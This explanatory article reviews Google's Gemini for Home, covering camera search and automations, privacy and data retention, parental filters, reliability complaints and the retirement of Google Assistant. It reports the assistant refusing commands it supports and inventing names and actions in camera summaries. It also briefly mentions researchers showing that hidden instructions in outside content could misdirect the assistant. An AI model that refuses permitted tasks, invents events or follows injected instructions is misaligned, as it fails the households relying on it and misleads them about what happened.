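The search probably uses more than event descriptions. Gizmodo's *Google Nest Cam Outdoor (2025) Review* found that it also returned clips from continuous footage that the camera hadn't saved as events. Searches such as "person carrying a box" and "me in a hat" returned real matches. The search did worse when the reviewer put a phone on a table in front of the camera and asked whether anyone had left one outside. It returned three older clips of him looking at his phone, and when he asked about that day, it replied that it didn't track personal items like phones.

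With Live Search, Gemini checks a camera's current picture to answer questions such as "Are the garbage cans out front?" It can answer from the doorbell camera even if nothing was recorded when someone put the cans out. Before March, camera search covered only past events. Live Search can give a wrong answer if, for example, a parked car hides the cans.

Since 11 May, the voice assistant has been able to use facts that people save in Ask Home, such as "our nanny's name is Alice". To answer "When did the nanny come home?", Gemini can look up the name and search for a face that someone has labelled Alice. This works only if the family has saved the fact and labelled the face, and the camera got a good enough view of her.

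Until 2 June, only households in the United States could search their cameras by voice. Google then extended voice search of live and past footage to every country and language that the voice assistant supports. Subscribers in the 16 countries that joined in April had Gemini on their speakers for eight weeks before they could ask it about their cameras, although they could already search recorded events in the app. In Finland, a subscriber can read descriptions of the footage in Finnish but has to ask the speaker about it in English.

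### Home Brief and automations

Home Brief summarizes the day's events every evening in the app's Activity tab. People can change what goes into it by telling Ask Home, for instance, to mention any birds around the house. They can also ask for a summary of another topic or period. Home Brief leaves out any camera that has its Gemini features turned off. In the May update, Google also promoted asking a speaker or display for the brief.

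On 27 May, Google began letting users set other devices to respond to scenes on camera. A user describes a scene, chooses which cameras to monitor for it and selects what should happen when it occurs. Google's examples include "Car door left open", "Red BMW enters driveway" and "Raccoon near trash bin". These automations start when Gemini matches the video to the description, while ordinary ones start from a simple event that a device reports, such as a door opening or the humidity passing 60%.

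Google advises people to describe only things the camera can clearly see and to use general words such as "person". A name works too, but only with Familiar Faces, Google's face recognition feature for cameras.

Description errors matter more when they can trigger automations. Mistaking a cat for a raccoon puts an error in a Home Brief summary, but in an automation it can turn on the garden lights or wake the house with a loud announcement. Until a household has seen how often its cameras get things wrong, it makes sense to use these automations for alerts and lights, but not for anything that affects security.

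### What the cameras saw and what Gemini wrote

Davis, who had two dogs, tested the Nest Cam Outdoor by monitoring his backyard for a week soon after the October 2025 launch. The table compares his account of events with Gemini's descriptions and Google's alerts.

| What happened | What the system reported |
|---|---|
| His black dog was at the door | A black cat ran to the house and sat by the door |
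| His two dogs used the path | "Several" and later "various" dogs walked along it |
| The same person left in a teal jacket and came in with a backpack | One person left and someone else entered |
| He took out the rubbish | A person sat down to look into a box |
| Someone opened the door to let the dogs out | A person left the house |
| The garage door stayed shut | The garage door had opened |

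These errors have different causes. Gemini misread a single image when it confused a black dog with a black cat. Counting two dogs as several was a memory error, since Gemini seems to have treated each appearance as a new animal. Davis saw the same error with people who left the frame and came back a few minutes later in clothes of the same colour. The description of a person sitting down to look into the box is more worrying, because Gemini added an action that never took place, and a reader who wasn't there would have no reason to doubt it.

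Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (October 2025) collected reports of invented names. One Reddit user got a summary in which "Michael" took out the trash, but the user had done it himself and no Michael lived there. A man who lived alone was identified as "Sarah", with two dogs instead of one. Android Authority couldn't verify either story and found no wider pattern. A language model could easily make this mistake, though, because a sentence about someone taking out the trash reads more naturally with a name in it.

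Another user, in Australia, complained in May 2026 that Gemini kept calling cats raccoons, which don't live wild there, and sometimes mistook kangaroos and wallabies for people. The user had given Australia as the location. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* suggests that Google may have trained the system on too few images from outside the United States. That seems plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini sometimes recognised kangaroos.

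SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* reports better results with a doorbell camera. Gemini made few errors when asked about packages and dog walks, although its answers were very slow. On Halloween it correctly reported a person in a grim reaper costume. A doorbell camera films people close up, which may make them easier to describe than animals at the far end of a yard, but two testers, one with a doorbell camera and one with a backyard camera, are too few to confirm this.

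In response to the reports of invented names, Google told Android Authority that the features were in early access and that it was "investing heavily in improving accurate identification", partly by using corrections from users. It didn't explain where the names Michael and Sarah came from.

Some of Google's later changes address the errors in these reports. On 22 December 2025, it announced that it had improved the library of face images that the cameras compare people with, which had included blurred and incomplete faces, and that the cameras had become better at telling cats from dogs at a distance. In June 2026 it added Pet Memory, which lets people give Gemini a pet's name and species so that descriptions can use "Fido" instead of "a dog". This works on indoor Nest cameras and some other companies' models, so it wouldn't have helped with Davis's outdoor camera. Three weeks later Google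 updated face and sound detection again, as McNeal reported.

Google gave no error rates with the December and early June changes. Davis tested the product for a week before any of these changes, so his results describe it at launch and may understate how well the version that households in Europe and Japan could first search by voice in June worked. The Australian complaint suggests that animals, at least, were still a problem in May.

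### What Google keeps when someone speaks

According to Google's privacy page for its home products, a speaker stays in standby and sends no speech to Google or anyone else until it detects "Hey Google". It then sends the request to Google's servers. Google collects a transcript of the request and Gemini's reply, but collects the audio only if the user has turned on a separate setting for sharing recordings.

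A setting called Home History controls how long Google keeps the transcript. When it is on, Google saves an adult's requests for 18 months by default. The user can change that to 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. When Home History is off, Google still keeps requests for up to 24 hours to run the service, keep it secure and deal with feedback.

When Home History is on, Google also uses the activity to develop its services, including by training generative AI models. On another help page, Google says it doesn't use personal data to train generative models "outside of Google Home". The two statements are compatible if Google uses the requests to train only the models behind Gemini for Home. Someone who doesn't want that can turn Home History off, and the stated uses of the 24-hour copy don't include training.

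Users can delete a single request, the last hour or day of activity, a chosen period or everything, according to Google's *Manage &amp; delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Google tries to remove the activity from view immediately and then begins deleting it from its storage systems. Turning off Home History doesn't delete existing activity unless the user chooses "Turn off and delete activity".

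Google says that human reviewers, including some who work for other companies, may also read and annotate some of this text, and it warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It takes steps to separate the text from the user's identity first. Reviewers don't get video footage, audio recordings or personally identifiable information unless the user agrees separately. But a request such as "Remind me to call the clinic about my test results" can be private even without a name on it.

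Google asks for separate consent to use camera clips. When people rate a clip's description, they can choose to let Google use the clip to improve its products and train AI. If they later withdraw consent, Google uses the data it already received only for troubleshooting.

Google says it doesn't use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads, but if someone asks for a song, the music service's own terms then apply. With Google Assistant, Google may use the text of spoken requests to personalise ads, though not the recordings.

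### Visitors and the seconds after a reply

The promise about standby doesn't cover the few seconds after a reply when Continued Conversation keeps the microphone on. If a host asks for the weather and a visitor then tells the host, "My flight leaves at six," those words may reach Google's servers even if Gemini correctly ignores them. In standby, they wouldn't be sent. Whether they are sent during the listening period depends on whether Google filters out side talk on the speaker or on its servers, which it hasn't explained.

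The visitor had no say in this because an administrator turns on the setting for the whole home. The administrator's acceptance of Google's terms covers "all current and future devices and users in the home". Google asks the administrator to discuss the terms with children and guests and to make sure others know that the microphone stays on. The device's lights also show when it is listening, but a visitor would need to know what they mean.

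Google treats unidentified guests differently and doesn't train its AI models on their recordings or transcripts. It stores the transcripts "temporarily" to fix technical problems but doesn't say for how long. Guests have no Home History where they can look up or delete what they said.

This protection presumably depends on Voice Match. If it wrongly matched the visitor's voice to a resident's, the remark could end up in that resident's history. The host's remarks that aren't meant for Gemini have less protection. If Gemini mistakes one for a request and Home History is on, Google may keep the transcript for 18 months and use it for training.

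A sound that resembles "Hey Google" can also wake the speaker. Google says it uses transcripts of the resulting recordings to reduce accidental activations for everyone.

### The $68 million settlement

Accidental recordings by Google Assistant led to a long US court case, which *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026) traces back to complaints from 2019. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026), the plaintiffs accused Google of illegally recording private conversations after Assistant switched on by mistake, and of passing on the recordings for targeted advertising.

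Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle privacy claims over Google Assistant. A federal judge gave the settlement final approval that autumn, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 19 October 2026). The lawyers receive $22.7 million, and 1.49 million claimants share most of the rest in payments between $2 and $56. The amount left after lawyers' fees averages about $30 per claimant, before any other costs. The judge also halved the awards for four plaintiffs to $5,000.

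Google denied using the recordings for advertising in the way the plaintiffs described and settled without admitting liability, according to TechRepublic's *Google to Pay $68M in Privacy Lawsuit Over Recorded Conversations*. The case did not go to trial, so no court decided whether the recordings were illegal. Because it concerned Assistant, the settlement also doesn't show how a court would treat a remark that Gemini picks up while listening for a follow-up. Google's promise not to use Gemini for Home interactions for advertising would address that part of the complaint, but a person could still object to being recorded.

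### Filters, quiet periods and voice recognition

The response filter limits Gemini's answers on sensitive topics. By default, it applies to guests. An adult can extend it to everyone or turn it off, but children whose voices Gemini recognises always get filtered answers.

| Who is speaking | Home History | Filtered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adult whom Voice Match recognises | On, 18 months | No |
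| Recognised teenager above the local age of consent for data | Off, but can be turned on | Always |
| Recognised younger child | Locked off | Always |
| Guest or unrecognised voice | Not available | Yes, unless an adult turns the filter off |

Gemini treats a child whose voice it doesn't recognise as a guest, so the default filter still applies. But if parents turn the filter off because it keeps blocking visitors' questions, the child loses it too. Parents should therefore set up Voice Match for their children before changing the filter. Google advises homes with more than six people to prioritise supervised children, which suggests that Voice Match can learn only six voices.

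The filter can also be too strict. In May, Google adjusted its safeguards so that adults could more easily get answers such as a margarita recipe. Google also warns that the filters are imperfect. It asks parents to supervise their children and remind them that Gemini is a tool, not a friend.

The parental controls that Google added on 13 April cover time as well as content. Parents can limit screen time, pause access to devices and schedule quiet periods when Gemini isn't available. These apply either to supervised accounts and guests or to everyone in the home. A quiet period for the children's bedtime would therefore seem to stop a babysitter from using the speaker, unless Voice Match can identify the babysitter's voice.

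### Who may search the cameras

Video search has tighter limits than ordinary requests, because a question such as "When did she come home?" lets one member of a household check on another. In the app, only adults with administrator rights can use the Gemini camera features. But on smart displays, household members with Voice Match can search and view video history by voice, and an administrator can extend this to guests and children whose voices the system doesn't recognise. An adult member without administrator rights may therefore be able to search videos on a smart display that they can't search in the app.

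Google also offers a setting that controls whether displays show the clips or only give a spoken answer. Anyone nearby can hear a spoken answer, so it can still reveal private details, such as when someone came home.

Google offers face recognition only "in some regions", and Davis notes that it isn't available in Illinois. Where it is available, the owner has to turn it on and, depending on local law, may need visitors' consent before the camera scans their faces. A camera without it can still report that someone came to the door, but it can't use a saved face to tell the nanny from a stranger. Owners of Walmart's inexpensive Onn cameras gained access to face recognition on 25 November, according to *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more* (Schenck, 2026).

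These controls don't address interference from outside the home. In August 2025, two months before Gemini for Home launched, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that instructions hidden in outside content could misdirect a Gemini assistant connected to a home. Google responded by strengthening its defences, including by asking users to confirm some sensitive actions.

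## Reliability in use and the retirement of Google Assistant

Owners of Google's speakers complained about Gemini for Home for most of 2026, and reports became more favourable only in the second half of November. On 20 November, Google announced that it would retire Google Assistant on speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, so households that prefer the old assistant can keep it for only about eight more months.

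Google has published no failure rate for Gemini for Home, so the evidence comes from reviewers, commenters and reader polls. A reviewer who uses the product at home can show that a fault occurred there with known devices. A comment under an article is weaker evidence because nobody can check the commenter's device or setup. Neither reviews nor comments show how common a fault is. The two reader polls are also weak evidence of frequency, because they had only 64 and 29 votes, from readers who chose to take part.

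### Refused commands, wrong songs and lost functions

On 24 November, *Poll* (Walker, 2026) quoted four readers on the retirement. One wrote that Gemini reported having no access to half the things Google Home used to do. This resembles the false refusals that Google said in May it had reduced, but it may have happened on the reader's phone. The reader had resisted Gemini there until it became mandatory, and was angry that the home would be next.

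Another reader wrote that Gemini couldn't run a good-morning routine and took a minute or more to set a reminder, often after the reader repeated the request. A third had switched to automations in place of spoken commands that "worked fine" under Google Assistant. If those automations control the same devices, the devices and their connections still work, and the fault is in how Gemini interprets the spoken command.

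Music requests can go wrong even when Gemini recognises every word. At launch, Google promised that people could ask for "the song of the year winner from 1990". If that means the Grammy award, the answer could be "Wind Beneath My Wings", honoured at the 1990 ceremony, or "From a Distance", honoured at the 1991 ceremony. Several singers have recorded each song, so Gemini has to choose a recording as well as a year. New releases are also difficult because a language model has no information about songs released after its training unless it can look them up.

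Some functions were missing or broken when people switched, although Google had promised in its launch Q&A that Gemini could do everything Assistant did. The release notes for 17 March 2026, more than four months after the first homes switched, list recurring alarms and snoozing as fixed. In April, Google also fixed faults in which Gemini wrongly said that a list or note didn't exist, or changed a list without showing the change on screen.

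Google had already removed other functions from Assistant. Android Authority's *Google is stripping away more Assistant features from Nest and Android devices*, from March 2025, lists Family Bell (scheduled announcements for the household), birthday reminders and live translation in interpreter mode. A year later, Google was offering spoken translation through Gemini Live, but households that had used it for free in Assistant now had to pay for a Google Home Premium subscription.

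Grush found that one cheap smart plug stopped working after he switched, although most of his generic devices carried over without trouble.

The table lists Google's fixes next to the complaints. The dates up to May come from Google's release notes, except the date for refused commands, which comes from later notes.

| Fault | Google's fixes in 2026 | Readers' comments in November |
|---|---|---|
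| Refusing commands it supports | 27 May | One complaint, possibly about a phone |
| Not running routines | 2 March, 28 April | One complaint |
| Slow or failed reminders | 2 March, 28 April | One complaint, from the same reader |
| Playing the wrong music | 2 March, 13 April, August | None |
| Losing lists and notes | 13 April | None |
| Inconsistent weather replies | 2 March, 17 March, 14 October | None |

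Google worked on several of these faults more than once, perhaps because the first repair failed or because each repair dealt with a different error. In March, for example, Google corrected the location and units in weather replies, and in October Oberoi reported that the replies had become more consistent. An empty cell in the last column doesn't show that a fault is gone, because Walker selected only four comments.

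### Why a language model is less predictable

Google warned in the launch Q&A that Gemini might respond differently from Google Assistant because it was a different assistant "built on Gemini". Such differences matter more for controlling a light switch, where usually only one response is right, than for a question about cooking, where a different answer may be just as good.

Georgia Tech professor Mark Riedl traced such errors to the function call, which has to be exact. For each token in the call, the model assigns a probability to every possible option, and the software picks one. Many systems add some randomness to this choice to make conversation more varied.

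A model that is nearly always right can still annoy people who use it all day, because small error rates add up. As an invented example, if a function call has 30 tokens and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole call is right about 97% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 30 times), assuming the errors are independent. A family that gives 20 commands a day would then see about four failures a week.

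Developers can remove the randomness by making the software always choose the most probable token. The result can still vary because the model's input probably changes with the recent conversation and the state of the devices, so "Turn off the lights" may reach the model with different context every evening. The company can also replace the model, and a phrase that used to work may then fail.

People who switch after several years with Google Assistant have already dropped the phrases that didn't work. Gemini therefore has to match Assistant on the phrases Assistant handled best, a harder test than a random selection of requests. These users may also never try the looser wording that Gemini was built to understand.

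Several of Google's fixes leave fewer decisions to the model. Since March, Gemini has used the home address from the app for weather, and the manufacturer's data to recognise a lamp with an unusual name. In February, Google added ready-made voice assistant actions to the automation editor, such as announcing the weather or playing a chime. Before that, people had to type a command, which the assistant interpreted each time the automation ran. They can still do this for anything the menu doesn't cover.

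A developer can also restrict the model to function calls in a valid format and check that the device exists before sending the command. These checks would have prevented many of the errors in HomeBench, the test of language models in simulated homes, but they can't prevent a valid command for the wrong lamp. Google has not said how many of them Gemini for Home uses.

Some failures have causes other than the model. If the link between Google and a lamp maker's account expires, the lamp stops responding whichever assistant the home uses. On 28 April Google added an app prompt that identifies an expired link and lets the owner repair it with one tap. It also added more diagnostic information to users' feedback reports, which should help its engineers distinguish these failures from those caused by the model.

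### From August's complaints to November's praise

In late August Google improved Spotify playback, lighting commands and broadcasts (Morgan, 2026, *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*), but the article's headline also included the words "people still aren't happy". Three updates followed in September. According to *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms* (Oberoi, 2026), the last made Gemini better at hearing people in noisy rooms and recognising several languages, and made the command for finding a lost phone more reliable.

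October's second update was much larger. Schenck called the list of changes "almost overwhelming" and noted that some entries, such as the promise that Gemini would understand people better, sounded familiar. Diaz (2026) wrote in *Gemini acting funny?* that Gemini had been "a little wonky lately". But the update did more for the app than for the voice assistant. Kellen (2026) wrote in *Google Home App Gets One of the Biggest Updates We've Seen* that the Gemini changes "aren't the star here", and many of the fixes were for cameras.

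Some users praised Gemini for Home after the November updates. On 23 November, Steele described a Reddit thread started by a Nest Mini owner who had switched mainly to stop the notifications about Gemini. The owner had expected it to be horrible and was surprised by how quickly the lights responded. Another commenter, with four Google Home Speakers and about 20 connected devices, reported that everything worked well. Others in the thread still complained of mistakes and inconsistent behaviour.

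Two days later, Keverenge wrote that the move from Assistant was taking "a more positive turn". That day's update also began showing the web sources for answers on some smart displays, so people can check a doubtful reply. Morgan (2026) reported in *Google’s latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* that Google had fixed a big problem with the Google Home Speaker.

Grush's account is the most useful of the favourable ones because he used Gemini on both old and new devices. On 3 December he wrote that the experience had been "rocky at first" but that even older devices, such as the original Google Home, had improved dramatically after the late-November updates. He had used the latest version for only a week or so, too short a time to know whether the improvement will last.

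The favourable reports are less independent than they look. Steele, Keverenge, Grush and Walker all write for Android Authority, and Walker's evidence of satisfied users is the same Reddit thread that Steele described. The opinions in comments also depend on where they appear, because a thread that opens with praise attracts people who agree and an article about the end of Google Assistant attracts people who will miss it.

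Walker's poll asked readers whether Gemini for Home had improved. The percentages for the 64 votes work out as follows:

| Answer | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| It has got better | 48% | 31 |
| It is as bad as ever | 27% | 17 |
| Always happy with it | 5% | 3 |
| Still on Google Assistant | 20% | 13 |

Excluding the 13 voters who hadn't switched, 31 of the remaining 51 (61%) saw an improvement. If those 51 were a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 74%. They weren't, so the uncertainty is larger.

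Grush's article included a poll on people's plans, which received 29 votes. Ten voters didn't use Google's smart-home devices. Of the other 19, eight were moving to another platform, three were giving up smart speakers, six were switching to Gemini and two were waiting. That made a majority of 11 to 8 for leaving Google, which two changed votes would have reversed.

Basic commands probably improved in November, at least for some households. Several people noticed lights and timers responding faster soon after Google announced work on speeding them up. There is much less evidence about routines, reminders and music, where a faster response doesn't help if Gemini does the wrong thing.

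### How Google Assistant lost its place in the home

In 2024, Google planned to keep Assistant on speakers and displays and improve it with Gemini models, while replacing it on phones, according to 9to5Google's *Google Assistant has a future on Nest speakers, displays*. A little over a year later, it launched Gemini for Home to replace Assistant on speakers and displays too.

Google was already cutting features from Assistant in January 2024, when Dukellis (2024), its vice president for Assistant, announced in *Changes we’re making to Google Assistant* that it would remove "underutilized features" to concentrate on quality and reliability. Steele interprets the second round of removals, in 2025, as a way of moving devices to Gemini.

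Some people in the Reddit thread suspect that Google made Assistant worse on purpose so that Gemini would look better. The removals don't show that Google damaged the commands it kept. Neglect would be enough to explain a decline, since a company has little reason to maintain a product it plans to close. Either way, someone who switched in November 2026 was comparing Gemini with a weaker Assistant than people had in 2023, which may account for part of the praise.

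Vargas (2026) reported in *Google Assistant finally has a shutdown date, and it’s only weeks away* that Google would begin replacing Assistant on eligible mobile devices on 4 September 2026, with cars and smart-home hardware temporarily unaffected. Speaker owners had eleven more months, although the headline of Holt (2026), *Google Assistant will vanish from Android phones and connected devices in September*, could lead them to think they would lose Assistant in September too.

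Google announced the home date in a post on its Home and Nest forum titled "A modern foundation for your smart home". In the post, which Schenck quotes, Google calls the result its "One Voice Experience". Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Is Shutting Down the Nest App and Assistant on Speakers* that Google's reason is to put its engineering and security work into one app and one assistant.

The same post announces the closure of the Nest app, which people with older thermostats, cameras and smoke alarms may still use. They have an earlier deadline than other users.

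| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2026 | Google begins replacing Assistant on eligible phones |
| 25 January 2027 | The Nest app stops working |
| 25 March 2027 | Google begins deleting Nest accounts that owners haven't moved |
| 2 August 2027 | Google retires Assistant on speakers and displays |

Settings and schedules from the Nest app move to the Google Home app automatically. Saved video clips don't transfer, so owners have to download them before 25 January (Slashdot, *Google Is Finally Retiring the Nest App Early Next Year*, 2026, quoting Engadget).

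### Homes that have not switched

According to Faisal, Google promises that every device it supports today will keep working through the change. Google has not said what will happen on 2 August in a home where nobody has accepted the invitation. It could switch the home automatically, or the speaker could prompt someone to finish the set-up in the app.

The difference matters because an administrator currently has to accept Google's terms and choose a content filter during set-up. A grandmother whose relative installed her Nest Mini years ago may never have opened the app. If Google requires someone to complete the set-up, her speaker could stop answering until the relative visits. Google says it will share more information before the deadline.

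Gemini for Home still didn't support Google Workspace accounts in late August. Unless Google adds support by next summer, households that use one will have to set up their homes again under another account or do without voice commands.

Grush advises people who own only Google's speakers to switch now. Waiting a few months also makes sense for a home where Assistant still works well, because Google is still fixing Gemini and doesn't let anyone switch back. The Reddit user with the Nest Mini had planned to return to Assistant by creating a new home in the app. They liked Gemini and never tested the workaround, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

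### Countries and languages without Gemini

Google Assistant's retirement date seems to apply everywhere, but Gemini for Home works in only 20 countries and ten languages. Google has sold its speakers in India and Brazil, for example, but neither country is included, and the supported languages don't include Hindi or Portuguese.

Faisal reports that Google plans to reach more countries "over the coming months" but doesn't name them. Schenck quotes Google's promise that Gemini will be "available across all devices", but this is about hardware and leaves unclear what will happen in countries without the service. Schenck expects some problems even with the hardware.

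Google has apparently added no country since Germany in June, and it has eight months to cover the rest. A single expansion on the scale of April's could cover most of them. Otherwise, Google would have to keep Assistant running in some places, leave people with speakers that play music but don't take commands, or open Gemini for Home in a language that isn't the household's own, as it did in Finland.

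### Speakers from other companies

Google has promised to bring Gemini's core features to Assistant speakers made by other companies, but Grush found the rollout "inconsistent at best". Many of these products stopped receiving updates long ago, and he expects American owners to get the upgrade before owners elsewhere.

Google handled the Assistant software directly for many partners' products, so it can replace that software without much help from the manufacturers. Upgrading Sonos products is harder because Sonos added its own features and commands, though Grush expects support to come eventually.

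A speaker that hasn't received Gemini currently stays on a limited version of Google Assistant, as Grush's JBL display did. This presumably ends on 2 August 2027, since Google is retiring Assistant on home devices generally. A JBL or Lenovo owner who has heard nothing by the summer has reason to plan for the device to lose its voice commands, though it may still work as a loudspeaker. Sonos owners are better placed, because many Sonos speakers also work with Amazon's Alexa.

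### Amazon's Alexa+

Amazon is also replacing its older assistant. It launched Alexa+ in the United States in 2025 at $19.99 a month, or free with Prime, its shopping and streaming subscription. Google's basic voice assistant is free for everyone, so the cost of switching to Amazon depends mostly on whether the household already has Prime and on the price of new speakers.

Amazon let people who disliked Alexa+ return to the older Alexa with a spoken command, which makes Alexa+ much less risky to try than Gemini for Home. That option lasts only as long as Amazon keeps the older Alexa running. Leaving Google for Alexa+ wouldn't necessarily restore the old reliability, because Alexa+ has had similar trouble with basic commands.
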